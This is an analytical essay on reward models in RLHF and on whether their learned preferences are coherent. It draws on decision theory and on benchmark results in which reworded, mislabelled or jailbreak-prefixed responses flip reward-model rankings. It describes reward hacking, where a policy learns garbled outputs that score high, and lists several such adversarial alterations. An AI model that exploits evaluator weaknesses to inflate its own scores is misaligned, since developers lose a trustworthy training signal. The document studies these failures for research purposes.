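# Adversarial Inputs to Reward Models and the Coherence of Learned Preferences

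## How reward models learn preferences, and what makes preferences coherent

A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons to score the outputs of another AI system, usually a language model. Developers use the score as a cheap substitute for human judgment, both to pick the best of several answers and to train language models to produce answers that score higher. The second use is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to build the first ChatGPT, and Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used it too.

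Reward models make mistakes, and some of the mistakes are odd. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation, and to answers with random text in the middle. It is hard to imagine a human labeller who wanted that. An output of this kind, with a high score and low quality by the standard that the developers had in mind, is an *exploit*. (The general word for a learned system that scores or compares outputs is *evaluator*; a reward model is one kind.)

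Philosophers and economists have tests for whether a set of preferences is coherent, though they designed them mostly with buyers and gamblers in mind. How those tests relate to exploits depends on how a reward model learns its preferences.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from comparisons in which a labeller sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In an example from Zeng, Viano and colleagues' *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to plead lack of time, and adds that professors have to deal with it. The labeller picks the first. Developers ask for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, comparisons are often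 easier for people and more reliable.

To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $p = e^r$, where $r$ is a score that can be any number, positive or negative, this becomes

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

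If one response scores 1 higher than another, the predicted probability that people will choose it is $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$. The probability is 0.88 for a gap of 2, 0.95 for a gap of 3, and 0.5 when the scores are equal.

Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula from a model of how a labeller chooses. Each response has a fixed value, which the labeller perceives with some random error, and the labeller picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are those of the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula therefore assumes that there is one true scale of value and that conflicting choices are due to noise.

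The scorer itself is usually a language model with a new last layer, which puts out a single number for a prompt and response where the original would predict the next word. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started from a language model with 72 billion parameters. For each pair in the data, with $y_c$ the chosen response to prompt $x$ and $y_r$ the rejected one, training tries to lower the loss

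$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.693 when the two scores are equal, 0.313 when the chosen response scores 1 higher, and 1.313 when it scores 1 lower. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. As Lambert points out, adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, so the zero of the scale has no meaning. Because both responses answer the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would change no prediction either. Scores of 4 for an answer to one question and 2 for an answer to another therefore do not show that the first answer was better.

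Reward models vary widely in how accurately they learn preferences. In *OR Else* (2026), a small reward model (a trainable head on a frozen billion-parameter network, trained on 8,000 pairs) got only 60–61% of its own training pairs right. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing reward models score 95% or more on RewardBench, a standard test. The two figures come from different data, so they are only loosely comparable. Even the higher accuracy leaves room for problems, because the next stage of training optimizes for high scores, including any that the reward model gives by mistake.

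### Training a policy against the scores

Once the reward model is ready, developers freeze it and turn to the *policy*, the model that produces outputs and whose score they want to raise. They don't simply maximise the score. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the policy's average score, and the second penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the policy behaves exactly like the starting model, and it grows as the policy shifts probability towards outputs that the starting model rarely produced. Developers choose $\beta$, which sets how strongly drift is penalized.

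The exact solution to this problem is a policy that multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ therefore amplifies differences in reward. Suppose every ordinary answer to some prompt scores 0, while one garbled answer, which the starting model produces once in a million tries, scores 2. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier is $e^2\approx 7.4$, and the garbled answer's probability rises only to about seven in a million. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{20}$, or roughly 485 million, and the best policy produces the garbled answer more than 99% of the time. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the penalty's weight is typically small in practice.

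Real training only approaches this optimum, and the policy may never sample the garbled answer. If it does, and learns to produce such outputs, the result is called *reward hacking*.

### One score or one choice

Instead of scoring each option, a *pairwise judge* compares two and picks one. The judge is typically an ordinary language model with written instructions. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions to act as an impartial judge, compare the two answers without regard to their order or length, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Developers can also train a network to estimate directly how likely people are to prefer one response to another.

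The literature often calls language-model judges "generative reward models", which obscures a difference between reward models and pairwise judges. A reward model gives a response the same score regardless of which response it is compared with. A pairwise judge assigns no such score, so its verdicts on A against B and B against C don't constrain its verdict on A against C.

Ranking options by a single score guarantees two properties from decision theory, completeness and transitivity. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. However badly a reward model was trained, its ranking has both properties because the ordering of real numbers does.

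Completeness is the more disputed of the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that a rational agent need not have a view on every pair of options, as long as it could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a way to distinguish having no view from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will prefer the orange if the apple is made slightly worse, and vice versa, but someone who cannot compare them may still have no preference. By that test, equal scores from a reward model amount to indifference, since any change in either score breaks the tie, whereas a tie from a pairwise judge could mean either indifference or an inability to compare.

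The plainest failure of transitivity is a *cycle*, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle doesn't require confused thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball, and in each comparison finds the other two colours equally attractive. A pairwise judge could produce a cycle in the same way if different features decided different comparisons, but how often language models actually do so has to be measured.

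A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when no member's preferences do. If a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, some assignment of scores matches the majority's choices if and only if those choices contain no cycle. They also find by simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide labellers among the six possible rankings of three responses give a cycle. By symmetry, a reward model's best Bradley-Terry fit to the cyclic votes above gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50% preference within each pair, although the votes split 67% to 33%. The scores don't show the cycle, and the disagreement behind it appears only as noise.

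### The money pump

The classic objection to cyclic preferences is that they cost the agent money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a dealer who holds B and C makes it three offers.

| Trade | Agent now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 0 |
| Gives A and 1 for C | C | 1 |
| Gives C and 1 for B | B | 2 |
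| Gives B and 1 for A | A | 3 |

The agent preferred every trade, but it is back where it began with 3 less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. This is called a *money pump*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two assumptions that it needs: the agent must be able to rank packages that combine the items with money, and it must always be willing to pay at least a small amount for the better item, whatever it has already paid.

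An agent that knows all three offers in advance can escape this version. It foresees that it would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A after paying 3 in total. It prefers to keep C, so it declines the second trade and ends up with C for a payment of 1, which it considers a fair deal.

Gustafsson repairs the money pump by putting the payment first. The agent holds A and knows the whole schedule. It can pay 1 now to keep A. If it refuses, it may swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it may swap A for C. At the last step it would choose C over A, so the middle step is effectively a choice between B and C, where it would choose B. The first step is therefore a choice between paying 1 to keep A and ending up with B. The agent prefers A even at that price, so looking ahead leads it to pay for something it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

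The agent could still defend its choices by claiming that paying for A when A was free is a different and worse outcome than simply having A at that price. Its preferences then need not be the ones described in the story. Gustafsson replies that, with no limit on such distinctions, any sequence of choices would pass as rational. The proposed limit is that two outcomes should count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This matters for evaluators of text because two wordings can express the same answer. Requiring the answer to keep its rank under both wordings (description invariance) goes beyond requiring transitivity.

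The argument does not depend on whether swindlers are common. Gustafsson explicitly uses it to criticize the structure of the preferences, not to show that cycles are likely to do harm. A similar test applies to beliefs. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each fair by an agent's stated probabilities but together lose whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the statistician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "incoherent" if they are open to a Dutch book.

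### Adversarial inputs

An *adversarial input* is an input, found by optimisation or search, that makes the evaluator judge wrongly. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the brightness of each pixel in a picture by an amount too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier changes its answer. A small change is well defined for pictures because pixel values are numbers. The attacker can measure the distance between two pictures and keep it under a limit within which they still look the same.

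Text can't be varied continuously, because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next. Deleting "not" from a safety warning can reverse its meaning, while a thorough paraphrase may replace nearly every word and preserve it. It is debatable whether even harmless-looking edits should leave the score unchanged. Wu and colleagues observe that putting a response in quotation marks preserves its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, so a somewhat lower score would be fair. They therefore make the same kind of change to both responses in a pair and check whether the *ranking* stays the same. Changing a few words was enough to flip the ranking for one of the top reward models on RewardBench.

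Bukharin and colleagues define a successful attack differently, as a pair of responses that the reward model ranks in the opposite order from a trusted standard (human judges, or another model that stands in for them). This definition doesn't depend on what counts as a small change, so the response that the reward model scores higher can be as strange as the attacker likes. It does require a trusted standard, which isn't needed when a ranking flips under paraphrase, because the flip is suspect whichever response is better.

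A reward model that gives its top score to an unpunctuated ramble may still have a complete and transitive ranking of all possible strings. If so, no series of trades that each raise the score could lead an agent back to the string it started with. The ranking is orderly in this sense, though it puts a few strings where people would not. But the model's *apparent values*, meaning the standard that best explains its rankings of ordinary answers, might favour clarity and good sense. The ramble is a bad answer by that standard, yet the model ranks it first. This raises the question of whether exploits are mere errors or a sign that the learned preferences are incoherent.

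## How a single numerical score can still be incoherent

A reward model gives each text a single score, so its ranking of texts can't contain a cycle, even if it puts an unpunctuated ramble first. But a student who asks how to write to a professor usually cares about the advice rather than its exact wording, and many texts would give the same advice. The model can still rank the advice inconsistently, by placing one wording of it above a reply with different advice and another wording below that reply.

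### From texts to outcomes

Fix a prompt, and let $m$ be a map that sends each response $t$ to the outcome $m(t)$ that it describes. Two emails that apologise and propose the same new deadline in different words would have the same outcome. (Who decides what counts as the same is a hard question, which comes up below.) If $r(t)$ is the score of a response, the score is coherent over outcomes only if

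$$m(t)=m(t')\;\Rightarrow\;r(t)=r(t').$$

*Description invariance* requires all wordings of an outcome to share one score. Equivalently, there is a function $v$ of outcomes alone such that $r(t)=v(m(t))$ for every response $t$, where $v$ gives each outcome its shared score.

A small example shows how the condition can fail. Responses $a$ and $a'$ are two wordings of outcome A, and $b$ describes outcome B.

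| Response | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | A | 3 |
| $b$ | B | 2 |
| $a'$ | A | 1 |

The ranking of the three responses is transitive, but as a ranking of outcomes, it puts A above B and B above A. Preferences over outcomes can still be cyclic even though giving each response a single score prevents cycles among the responses themselves.

The prompt has to stay fixed because Bradley-Terry training leaves a free constant in the scores for each prompt, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) also notes. If someone rewords the prompt and all the scores drop by 2, that is not an error. The gap between two responses' scores, $r(x,y)-r(x,z)$, should stay the same when the prompt is reworded, because the constant cancels.

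People violate description invariance too. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) describes an experiment in which respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. All of them received the same statistics, but some read survival rates (90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and the period after it) and others read mortality rates (10 of 100 die). Under the survival wording, 18% of respondents chose radiation, which kills nobody during treatment but has worse survival after five years. Under the mortality wording, 44% chose it. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients.

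Tversky and Kahneman observe that people would satisfy invariance if they first converted every description into one standard form and then evaluated that. The formula $v(m(t))$ describes this procedure, with $m$ converting the description and $v$ evaluating the result. Listeners do something similar with ordinary speech, quickly forgetting whether a sentence was active or passive, but people don't do it reliably with choices. Nothing in the usual training loss makes a reward model do it either. The loss pulls two paraphrases towards equal scores only if labellers happen to compare them and split evenly.

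### Whether wording ought to matter

Tversky and Kahneman rank the principles behind expected utility theory by how convincing they are, and they place invariance above transitivity, as the one principle that everybody accepts. Theorists seldom state it because they build it into the way they describe the options.

In one experiment, respondents faced two choices together. Most took a sure gain of \$240 over a 25% chance of winning \$1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing \$1,000 over a sure loss of \$750. Together, these two popular options give a 25% chance of winning \$240 and a 75% chance of losing \$760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of winning \$250 and a 75% chance of losing \$750, which is \$10 better whether the respondent wins or loses. Respondents always chose the better combination when they saw these totals, but 73% chose the worse one when they saw the two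 choices without the totals.

*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) denies that description invariance is a general norm of rational behaviour. Kühberger's *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) takes framing effects as a sign that human judgement is adaptive, not simply irrational.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that rationality sometimes calls for sensitivity to frames. One of his cases is Agamemnon, who prefers following the will of Artemis to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. The table above shows the same pattern in a reward model.

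Sher and McKenzie (2022) seem to give the most useful version of the case in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, a commentary on Bermúdez. They argue that invariance assumes both that equivalent descriptions do not leak different information relevant to the choice and that the agent's preferences are complete.

The point about leaks applies fairly well to reward models. Suppose two answers to a medical question recommend the same dose, but one is full of spelling mistakes. An evaluator that can't check the dose has some reason to score the misspelled answer lower, since carelessness about spelling is weak evidence of carelessness about medicine. A *higher* score for an answer with random text in the middle would be much harder to defend.

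Incomplete preferences are a weaker defence of a reward model whose scores change with wording. Sher and McKenzie imagine someone who values a mug at between \$5 and \$10, with no exact price at which they are indifferent. The wording of an offer can tip this person's choice without harm, provided they never take something that is definitely worse. A reward model's own ranking has no such gaps. One could still argue that the labellers' preferences have gaps, which the scores fill arbitrarily, and that small differences between paraphrases are therefore harmless because nobody had a view about which was better. But this argument covers only close calls, and not cases where an exploit outscores a good answer, because the exploit is definitely worse.

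Agamemnon knows that both descriptions fit one act, and he has reasons under each. A reward model scores each response on its own, without comparing it to a paraphrase, so a defence of people who consider one act under two descriptions doesn't obviously extend to it. Description invariance therefore seems like a good default for reward models, except where the wording carries information or people have reason to care about style for its own sake.

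### Three charges against a score

A critic of a reward model's score could mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

| Charge | What the score conflicts with | What the critic needs |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Human judgement of the same texts | A trusted ranking |
| Dependence on wording | The model's own score for an equivalent text | A judgement that the two texts are equivalent |
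| Conflict with apparent values | The standard that best explains the model's other rankings | A way to find that standard and extend it to new texts |

If a reward model prefers flattery to honesty however each is worded, error is the only failure in the table that applies to it, because it does have a $v$, although a bad one.

In the opposite case, a reward model matches people's choices perfectly and depends on wording because those choices do. If a model trained on the lung cancer choices fitted them exactly, the Bradley-Terry formula would put surgery's score $\ln(0.82/0.18)\approx 1.52$ above radiation's under the survival wording, but only $\ln(0.56/0.44)\approx 0.24$ above under the mortality wording. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the gap between the two treatments unchanged, so such constants can't explain the difference. The model would violate description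 invariance because it predicts the respondents' choices as well as any model could.

Sensitivity to wording may be a practical problem for reward models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that annotators often construct a preference on the spot or answer without having one. It proposes stability under equivalent wordings as one test of a genuine preference. In two datasets of human feedback, annotators' inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If annotators' judgments change with the wording, a reward model that predicts them more accurately could be less coherent.

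Some definitions in the literature do not separate a reward model's errors from its sensitivity to wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts a change to a pair of responses as meaning-preserving only if the responses keep their substance *and* humans still prefer the same one. A reward model is unstable if it ranks the original pair correctly and the altered pair wrongly. By this definition, every instability is also an error, and a model that copied every human framing effect would count as completely stable. The definition is reasonable if the aim is to protect training from bad scores. It is less suited to testing whether preferences are coherent, because it takes the coherence of human judgement for granted.

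The same work also shows how much a judgment that a score violates invariance depends on the outcome map $m$. One of its alterations adds a warning to the better answer that the response may be harmful or misleading, and adds a line to the worse answer calling it helpful and safe. The authors treat the substance as unchanged, but a reader who gets a correct date followed by a warning not to trust it has arguably received something worse than the date alone. If $m$ accounts for everything the text conveys, the answers with and without the warning map to different outcomes, and a lower score for the one with the warning need not violate invariance.

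### The argument from an exploit to incoherence

Conflict with apparent values is the most ambitious of the charges, and it is the one people seem to have in mind when they say that an exploit reveals something incoherent about a reward model. Let $e$ be an exploit and $g$ a good ordinary answer to the same prompt. The argument goes:

1. The model's rankings of ordinary answers fit some standard $V$.
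2. The model ranks $e$ above $g$.
3. $V$ ranks $g$ above $e$.
4. Therefore no single standard fits both the ordinary rankings and the ranking of $e$.

As it stands, the argument is invalid. The three premises show that $V$ doesn't fit everything, but they don't rule out another standard that does, and the score $r$ itself obviously does. To reach the conclusion, one has to add that no other *acceptable* standard fits everything, and then explain what makes a standard acceptable, which is what most of the disagreement is about. The stated premises are also worth examining.

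A reward model's rankings of ordinary answers can fit a standard without fitting it perfectly. If "clear, sensible and polite" predicts 95% of those rankings, the other 5% go against it, and the exploit could be one more miss of the same kind. Calling the model incoherent is only interesting if the exploit is a much bigger miss than the usual ones.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* raises a more radical doubt, which it describes as low-confidence speculation. It suggests that humans, animals and learned systems don't have one fixed standard, and that their values are context-dependent influences on their decisions. If reward models are like that, there is no $V$ for an exploit to violate.

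A reward model whose preferences vary with context isn't necessarily incoherent. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how reward models score one-word answers to questions about the greatest and worst things ever. For the worst thing, words with negative sentiment scored higher, a reversal that a single standard ("answer the question") predicts. The study also found that the models' sensitivity to whether a word was appropriate depended on how the question was framed, which is harder to explain with a single standard. It looks more like the models learned a standard well in some contexts and roughly in others.

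The premise that the exploit ranks high is the easiest to check, as long as the exploit is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. An exploit that scores 9 does not rank high if good answers to that prompt score 12. Attacks that produce gibberish or corrupted answers satisfy the premise when their output outscores good answers to the same prompt.

**The standard ranks the exploit low.** The evidence for $V$ doesn't establish this, because it comes entirely from ordinary answers and $e$ isn't one. A standard that rewards clarity and good sense everywhere agrees about every ordinary answer with a standard that does the same but ranks certain garbled strings, including $e$, above everything else. Only the first ranks $e$ below $g$. Calling the first standard "the model's apparent values" assumes one way of extending the pattern beyond ordinary answers, and the ordinary rankings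 can't show whether that way is right.

### The objection that any behaviour fits some utility function

Someone could accept all this and still argue that the reward model simply values those strings, since people also have odd tastes and oddness alone doesn't make a taste incoherent.

The general form of this objection comes from Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, which argues against the idea that coherence theorems imply a highly intelligent AI must pursue goals. For any policy, let $U(h,a)=1$ if the policy would take action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises $U$ because it scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less. Shah adds that if nothing is uncertain, most of the usual axioms impose no constraint, leaving only the requirement that preferences over outcomes be transitive.

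A reward model doesn't need the construction, because its score $r$ is already a utility function, and preferences based on numerical scores are transitive. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who goes on to criticise Shah's argument, points out that rationality doesn't restrict what one can want. Somebody who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump, because they wanted to visit Paris. By the same reasoning, no list of scores for strings, however bizarre, could show that a reward model is incoherent. I think this is correct about strings. The argument from exploits therefore works only if we restrict what the preferences can be about.

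*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows how restricting what an agent can value makes coherence a meaningful constraint. In its main example, an agent can move from any state to any other at each step, and it values only the state where it ends up. Suppose its policy is always to stay where it is. Staying in state A is optimal only if A is at least as good as B, and staying in B is optimal only if B is at least as good as A. The same holds for every pair, so the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good. If the agent could also value the steps along the way, any policy would be optimal for some utility function. The post concludes that coherence means maximising utility over "some specific stuff", and that critics who allow utility over anything are addressing a different claim.

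For reward models, the relevant preferences are over outcomes. A value function $v$ over outcomes fits a ranking of responses if no response ranks above another whose outcome has a strictly higher value. In the table above, ranking $a$ over $b$ requires $v(A)\ge v(B)$, and ranking $b$ over $a'$, which also leads to A, requires $v(B)\ge v(A)$, so A and B must tie. A numerical score can still put $a$ strictly above $b$, but no strict preference between the outcomes can explain that ranking.

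Applied strictly, the test can let one bad string erase almost the entire ranking. Suppose the highest-scoring response is an exploit that describes the same outcome as a plain answer near the bottom. Every outcome whose response scores between them must then tie with that outcome. This seems too harsh for a model whose other ten thousand rankings make sense. A gentler test counts the fewest responses that must be set aside for some $v$ to fit the rest. If they are a few strange ones, the incoherence is *local*. One can also measure the spread of scores among wordings of the same outcome. If that spread is never more than $\varepsilon$, giving each outcome the midpoint of its range reproduces every score to within $\varepsilon/2$.

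These tests depend on $m$, and a bad choice of $m$ makes them trivial. If every string is its own outcome, no scorer can violate description invariance, and Shah's objection applies in full. If all polite answers are one outcome, every useful reward model fails. Gustafsson proposes that outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, but this is hard to apply without already knowing what rationality requires of a text scorer. Tversky and Kahneman ask whether the decision maker, on reflection, would see two descriptions as the same problem. A reward model doesn't reflect, so someone has to do so for it, most naturally its developers. They built the score to stand in for judgements about answers, so it seems fair to require that it respond only to distinctions that matter for answers. This requirement comes from the score's purpose and isn't a theorem about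 preferences in general.

Grace's own reply to Shah appeals to what happens inside the system rather than restricting outcomes. Two parked cars might each contain a couple, one happy to sit there and the other unable to agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. From outside, both cars are doing the same thing, but only the second contains a conflict, and sooner or later it will probably drive off. Likewise, behaviour that an observer can rationalise is still incoherent if the preferences that produce it conflict.

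This could matter for reward models if their internal activations distinguish exploits from good answers while the final score does not. But Grace grants that it isn't obvious what inside a creature corresponds to preferences, and that coherence arguments may not apply to something that has none. With a reward model that worry is serious. An activation that responds to garbled text might be a detector of garbling with no bearing on value. (Shah, for what it's worth, responded to Grace by saying that the original argument had meant something different.)

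Ronny Fernandez gives a third response in a comment on *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepting that any system can be modelled as maximising utility and asking when it is a good idea to do so. "Clear and sensible" is a short description that predicts a great many rankings, whereas "clear and sensible, plus top marks for the following forty thousand strings" is mostly a list. On this view, reading scattered exploits as strange tastes explains nothing, even though it isn't false.

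The reply is weaker for exploits that follow a simple rule. A preference for answers without punctuation takes only a few words to describe, and that description might predict new cases well. So the more regular an exploit is, the stronger the case for calling it a bad learned value rather than incoherence.

### Whether apparent values can do without human judgement

If we could infer a reward model's apparent values from its scores alone, without human opinions about quality, then a score that conflicted with those values would be a purely internal fault, clearly separate from error.

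Part of this is feasible. For instance, one can define "ordinary" responses as those the starting language model produces with reasonable probability, rather than those people consider normal. One could then fit a simple standard to the reward model's rankings of those responses and see what that standard predicts for the exploit.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour when nobody knows how rational it is. Any behaviour can be explained by many different combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. For example, the agent might want what it gets and be good at getting it, or want the opposite and be bad at getting it. Mindermann and Armstrong show that neither observing more behaviour nor preferring simpler explanations settles which explanation is right.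 Inferring the agent's goal also requires some assumption about what counts as a mistake.

The same ambiguity affects a reward model. It could value clarity and make mistakes on garbled text, or it could value exactly what it scores highly and make no mistakes. Both interpretations fit the same scores, and the second is arguably simpler because it doesn't need a theory of mistakes. People prefer the first because they know what the training was for and what garbled text is worth, so the argument still relies on human judgement, even if only at a late stage.

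It takes less interpretation to call a reward model's scores incoherent when they depend on wording. Bukharin and colleagues found corrupted answers with random text in the middle. If such an answer scores lower once the random text is deleted, a critic only has to judge that the deleted text had no meaning, without judging the answer's quality or having a theory of the model's values. A missing full stop allows much the same test. Pure gibberish has no clean version to compare it with, so calling its score incoherent still depends on a view about which standard the model was following everywhere else.

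## Rankings that change when the wording changes

Researchers test description invariance directly by rewriting a text without changing its meaning and checking whether a reward model still ranks it the same way. A model could pass this test by ignoring meaning altogether, so it must also detect when a small change in wording changes the meaning.

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models on pairs of questions that look alike but need different answers. One pair asks for the primary colours in additive colour models (red, green and blue) and in subtractive ones (cyan, magenta and yellow). Given one of the two questions, a reward model should score the matching answer higher. Reward models with 7 billion parameters did so 53.6% of the time, little better than chance, while people did so 82.8% of the time. On ordinary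 test pairs from the same datasets, the reward models scored 75.6%.

The study also kept the answer fixed and checked which of the two questions gave it the higher score. The matching question did so 49.4% of the time, which is less alarming than it looks because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Shen and colleagues call both results "reward inconsistency", but a model that confuses two kinds of colour mixing is making an error about content and could make the same error under every wording.

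### Rewriting RewardBench

Wu and colleagues tested invariance directly with reWordBench, a benchmark that alters pairs of responses from RewardBench in 28 ways. The better response in each pair is already known. Some alterations follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation or a random Twitter handle at the end. Others imitate everyday noise with typing errors, machine paraphrases, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. The rest target Python code, mathematics or safety. The researchers tested seven reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters and three pairwise judges with 8 to 70 billion, all from the top of RewardBench's leaderboard in December 2024.

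The tests compare rankings instead of raw scores, which allows a reward model to penalize style fairly and also works when an alteration changes the prompt. But rankings hide a lot of change in the scores. Some alterations changed the raw scores drastically while barely affecting accuracy. This matters because a policy in training responds to the size of the scores as well as their order.

The change in accuracy can also understate how many rankings change. If an alteration turns 10% of pairs from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, accuracy drops by only 2 points, although 18% of the rankings have changed. QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 70% to 91% when the comment "# bad" followed every line of both programs, which is as much a sign of dependence on wording as a fall of the same size.

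Quotation marks and extra spaces made little difference to most models. Paraphrases did more harm, taking the largest reward model from 83% to 68% and a judge with 70 billion parameters from 92% to 82%. Some of the largest falls came from these alterations (guessing would give 50%):

| Alteration | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the answer formats in mathematics problems | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 73% |
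| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 51% |
| Quote the better response in the prompt and say to ignore it | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 87% | 44% |
| Encode the prompt by shifting each letter two places | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 19% |
| Append the wrong program to the right one, and the reverse | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 86% | 13% |
| Label the right program's lines "bad" and the wrong one's "good" | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |
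| Put a jailbreak before a harmful request | Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 91% | 8% |

A model that couldn't make sense of the altered text would score near 50%. At 10%, it is quite reliably following some cue that leads it to the wrong ranking. For the labelled programs, that cue is presumably the labels. The labels don't change how the programs run, so a grader who cares about working code has no reason to change the order. The appended code makes no difference either, because it comes after a return statement and never runs.

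Other rows are weaker evidence of incoherence. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety rules) changes what the user is asking for. Developers still want the refusal ranked first, so ranking it lower is an error, but the rule it breaks is about safety rather than coherence. When the prompt quotes the better response and says to ignore it, marking that response down is arguably fair, because it looks like a copy of the text the user wanted ignored. The shifted letters test whether a model can decode a cipher. With the lookalike letters, a human reader sees no change, so the ranking clearly violates invariance from that reader's point of view, but the most likely cause is that the model can no longer read the text.

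Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the everyday noise doesn't always preserve meaning. In their examples, converting text to speech and back turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", and deleting a random word removes "live" from a question about animals that live in the ocean. For the riskier alterations, they required an automatic similarity score of at least 0.7, a fairly loose standard.

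The mathematics result is the most convincing. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading that reads "# Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics alone. Accuracy for one reward model fell from just over 95% to 73%. Suppose that correctness adds $c$ to the gap between the two scores and the box adds $f$. The gap is $c+f$ before the swap and $c-f$ after it, so a pair goes from right to wrong only if $f$ is larger than $c$. The box therefore counted for more than the right answer in more than a fifth of the pairs. It is reasonable for a reward model to favor boxes, since they make answers easy to find, but it is hard to defend giving them more weight than correctness. The model still takes the mathematics into account, or its accuracy would have fallen well below 73%. Not every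 model had the problem, and internlm2-20b-reward went from 94% to 95%.

### Penalising differences between paraphrases

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is to train for invariance. They take a dataset in which each response $y$ already has a score $s$, have a language model write a paraphrase $\tilde y$, and minimise the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

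The first term fits the model's score to the known score. The second is zero when the response and its paraphrase get the same score, and $\alpha$, set to 10, controls the weight of this second term. The table below compares a model trained with the penalty to one trained without it. The last two columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Category | Training | Original accuracy | Accuracy after alteration | Loss from paraphrase | Loss from other alterations |
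|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat | Penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Hard chat | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Hard chat | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Safety | Penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |
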